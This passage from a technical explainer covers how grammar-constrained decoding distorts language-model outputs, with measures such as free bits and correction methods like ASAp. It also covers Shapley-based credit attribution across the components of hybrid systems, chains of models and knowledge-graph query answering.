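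The checker was incomplete, so it also rejected some valid programs. For example, it did not allow a function to use a name that the program declares later. When a model was about to write such a program, the checker forced it into improbable text, and the model sometimes kept writing until it ran out of time or tokens. This happened in 3.5% of Qwen's runs with the checker, so it explains at most about a third of the 10-point drop. In other cases, the model presumably finished a program, but a worse one than it would have written without the checker.

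In another experiment, Biagiola and colleagues varied how complete a syntax checker was. A complete checker improved correctness by 2.5% to 54%, depending on the model, while incomplete ones lowered it by up to 97%. Someone looking only at the failed programs might have blamed the models. Fine-tuning the models to suit the type checker also helped, and cut timeouts by 53% to 73%. These experiments didn't change the task descriptions, so they measure the checker's overall effect but don't link it to particular words.

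### How much choice the grammar left

A developer can also record how many tokens the grammar permitted at each step. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, summarize this in a number they call free bits:

free bits = Σₜ log₂ |Mₜ|

where |Mₜ| is the number of permitted tokens at step t. A forced token adds log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and a choice among eight tokens adds 3. An output of ten tokens, six of them forced and four with eight options each, therefore has 12 free bits. With no grammar and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, ten tokens would have about 170.

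Zhang and colleagues used free bits to investigate why a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, failed at a task in TileLang, a specialized language for numerical programs. They loosened the grammar for one part of the program in stages, which raised the free bits from 92 to 287, then 538, then 998. All programs compiled at 92 and 287 free bits, two of only three runs compiled at 538, and none compiled at 998. The one failure at 538 had an unrelated cause. The last stage changed a single rule, allowing the model to use any name instead of only those the program had declared, and every failure at that stage came from an undeclared name. The extra freedom alone was evidently not the problem, since tripling the free bits at the first stage had caused no failures.

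Free bits don't account for the transformer's probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In the earlier example with tokens a, b and c, forbidding either a or c leaves two options, which is one free bit, but only forbidding a changes the greedy output. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a mask that removes only the top-ranked token changes the output but lowers the free bits by about a hundred-thousandth of a bit, while a mask that leaves only the top-ranked token lowers them by 17 bits at that step without changing the output.

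A companion measure can fill this gap. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the transformer gave to the permitted tokens at step t, before masking, and let

R = −Σₜ log₂ Zₜ

Forbidding a leaves Z = 0.335 and adds 1.58 bits to R, whereas forbidding c leaves Z = 0.910 and adds 0.14 bits. R is large when the mask removes tokens to which the transformer gave high probability. Recording at each step whether the mask removed the top-ranked token would also show which greedy choices it changed.

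### How masking shifts whole outputs

In systems that sample, step-by-step masking multiplies the transformer's own probability for a valid output by exactly 2 to the power of R. Two valid outputs to which the transformer assigns equal probability can therefore have very different probabilities after masking.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate this with a model that writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts 17 of the 32 possible strings: all 16 that start with 1, and 00000. Since the model gives every string the same probability, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

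Masking gives a different result. Both digits are permitted at the first step, so the system writes 0 half of the time. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other 16 has a probability of 1/32. The mask removes half of the probability at each of the last four steps of 00000, so R is 4 and the string's probability is 16 times its original 1/32. For the other strings, the mask removes nothing and R is 0.

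To get the right distribution, the system would have to multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete a valid output without masking. After a 0, that chance is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and after a 1 it is 1. The weights for the first digit are then 1/32 and 1/2, which give probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary masking is exact only if this chance is the same for every permitted token.

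The grammar in this example comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* by Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), who asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Mixtral complied about 90% of the time without a grammar but only 30% of the time with the mask, because the mask often forced it into 00000. The model and the grammar both work as intended, and the error comes from how decoding combines them, but a developer might conclude that the model cannot follow the instruction or that the grammar has a bug.

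Park and colleagues proposed a correction called ASAp, which learns from its own samples. After producing 00000, it adds up the probability of the forbidden tokens at each step and lowers its estimate of how often a first digit of 0 leads to a valid string, so it starts with 0 less often. They proved that the estimates become exact in the limit, but this can take very long. On some program-writing tasks, the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. On one task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and ordinary masking produced 12, but on another, ASAp produced 69 and ordinary masking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved about the same set of problems.

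More recent corrections try to avoid the repeated sampling. Özgü and colleagues train a small model in advance on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to estimate how likely the output is to end up valid, given the parser's current state and a candidate token. Their simplest full version matched or beat ordinary masking on 12 of 14 grammars for small logical formulas, at about the same speed. It came closer to the right distribution on three of four text-to-SQL queries from Spider and was further away on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables.

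Nie and colleagues measured the distortion with a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outputs. The distance is 0.44 in the 17-string example. They found distances from 0.17 to 0.68 when Qwen3-8B wrote JSON with 3 to 24 valid outputs. Exact calculation removed the distortion in these small cases, but Nie and colleagues prove that it is intractable for grammars in general.

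Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *GrammarRL* and change the transformer. They point out that greedy decoding under a grammar can also lead to a poor output. In their example, the model scores "great" highest, but the grammar forbids it, so the model produces "real" instead and ends up with "real disaster" when "major success" was available. Training the model on outputs generated under the grammar improved greedy results by 9.8 points on average across three tasks. After such training, the transformer's own scores partly reflect the grammar, which makes it harder to tell whether the transformer or the grammar is responsible for an output.

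### Dividing credit among components

When a system has several components, the analyst can treat the components, rather than the words, as the players in a Shapley calculation. *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) does this for a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Such databases have many gaps. The system can answer each part of a query symbolically, by looking up recorded links, or neurally, with a network that also predicts missing ones. The network is not a transformer, but the method doesn't depend on the type of network.

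The value v(S) is the number of places by which the answer moves up the ranking when the parts in S run neurally and the rest symbolically, compared with running everything symbolically. For a query with two parts, the Shapley value of part 1 is

φ₁ = ½ · v({1}) + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

which averages the effect of switching part 1 to the network over both settings of part 2. The queries have at most four parts, so exact values take no more than 16 runs.

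One query is for films distributed by subsidiaries of Time Warner, and the answer to explain is *The Animatrix*. The part of the query about distribution has a Shapley value of +9,963, and the part about subsidiaries has a value of −166. Together, they move the film up by 9,797 places. These values are surprising because the database records that Warner Home Video distributed the film but not that Warner Home Video belongs to Time Warner, so one would expect the network to be most useful for finding subsidiaries.

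Abbasi and Heindorf attribute this to the 14 other subsidiaries that the database records. Some, such as Warner Bros. Entertainment, resemble Warner Home Video in the network's representation, so the network links the film to them without using the missing fact. Using the network to predict subsidiaries can even make the results worse by adding wrong companies. A developer who saw only the final ranking might have concluded that the network had supplied the missing fact.

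Another test of the scores was to switch the highest-scoring part back to lookup. For queries with three conditions on one dataset, this lowered the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% when the right answer always comes first, by 37.1 points. Switching the part chosen by the best simpler method lowered it by 22.4 points. The test somewhat favours the Shapley values, because they are calculated from such switches.

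In this system, lookup can naturally replace the network, but a beam or a type rule has no obvious replacement. Shapley values are also ambiguous for components in the same way as for words. If the word "older" and the special rule are the two players in the table of four counts, each gets a value of 20, although neither has any effect without the other.

### Passing credit through a chain of models

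Another approach follows the credit backwards from the output, one component at a time. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, developed a method for chains in which one model's output is another's input. It compares the actual input with a baseline and passes credit back in proportion to the changes between them. If a chain has a single intermediate value c and a final output y, the credit of input i is

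creditᵢ = (contribution of i to Δc) · Δy / Δc

where Δ is the difference between the actual run and the baseline run.

Suppose one model computes c = 2x₁ + x₂, and a second outputs y = 12 if c is at least 2.5 and y = 0 otherwise. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, c rises from 0 to 3 and y rises from 0 to 12. The second model's gradient is zero at c = 3, so multiplying gradients along the chain gives both inputs a score of zero. The difference method instead divides the change in y by the change in c, which gives each unit of c a credit of 12/3 = 4. Since x₁ contributed 2 units and x₂ contributed 1, they get 8 and 4, which add up to the whole change in y. The method can therefore pass credit through a component with jumps, such as a decision tree.

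However, these are not the Shapley values of the complete chain. Neither input can lift c to 2.5 alone, so both are equally necessary and each should get 6. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate in general and exact when every model in the chain is linear. They recommend it for debugging and finding leads to investigate, and advise more exact methods for high-stakes decisions where feasible.

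They tested it on a simulated loan decision, in which a fraud score and a credit score feed into a bank's model. When they replaced the five most important of 22 features with baseline values, the method did about as well as the best black-box methods, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. They averaged the importance scores over 100 baselines because a single baseline can bias them. If the only baseline is an all-black image, black pixels get importance scores close to zero even when they matter.

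The method would be harder to apply to SmBoP, because SmBoP's components exchange trees as well as numbers. The method would have to divide the credit for a tree's survival in the beam, and integrated gradients has the same difficulty.

### Outside access and inside access

Most of these methods require more than the ability to submit questions and read the answers. But that outside access is enough for an analyst who only wants to know which words in a query affect the answer, because reruns can show this whatever the system's components are. Reruns can also be used to compare systems with quite different designs, and the results don't depend on the developer's description of the system. A user who wants to know how to reword a question doesn't need to know whether a rule or a transformer responded to it.

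Even unlimited reruns from outside a system may not show a developer how to repair it. Suppose two systems return the same query for every possible question, but one links "older" to `age` through a written rule, while the other's transformer learned the link in training. No black-box test can distinguish them. If the link is wrong for a new database, the developer can delete the rule in the first system but may have to retrain the second. An auditor faces a similar problem when a company promises to remove a dependence on some word. From outside, the auditor can only test a sample of questions. Someone with inside access can check whether a written rule is gone, but would still have to test for a learned dependence.

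Outside access can also be harder to get than inside access. Chen and colleagues point out that black-box methods have to query every model in a chain, which may be impossible when different companies own the models. With their method, a bank that buys fraud and credit scores from other companies calculates how much each score contributed to its model's output, and those companies divide that contribution among their own inputs. The companies have to agree on a set of baselines but can keep their models secret. However, the bank has to trust the other companies' attributions because it cannot check them.

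Some of the measures in this section can be used without the transformer's weights or gradients. Switching a filter off needs only a setting, free bits need the number of permitted tokens at each step, and R needs one probability per step. The operator of a closed text-to-SQL system could provide the setting, the counts and the probabilities through its ordinary interface, and outside analysts could then tell when a filter had changed a query.
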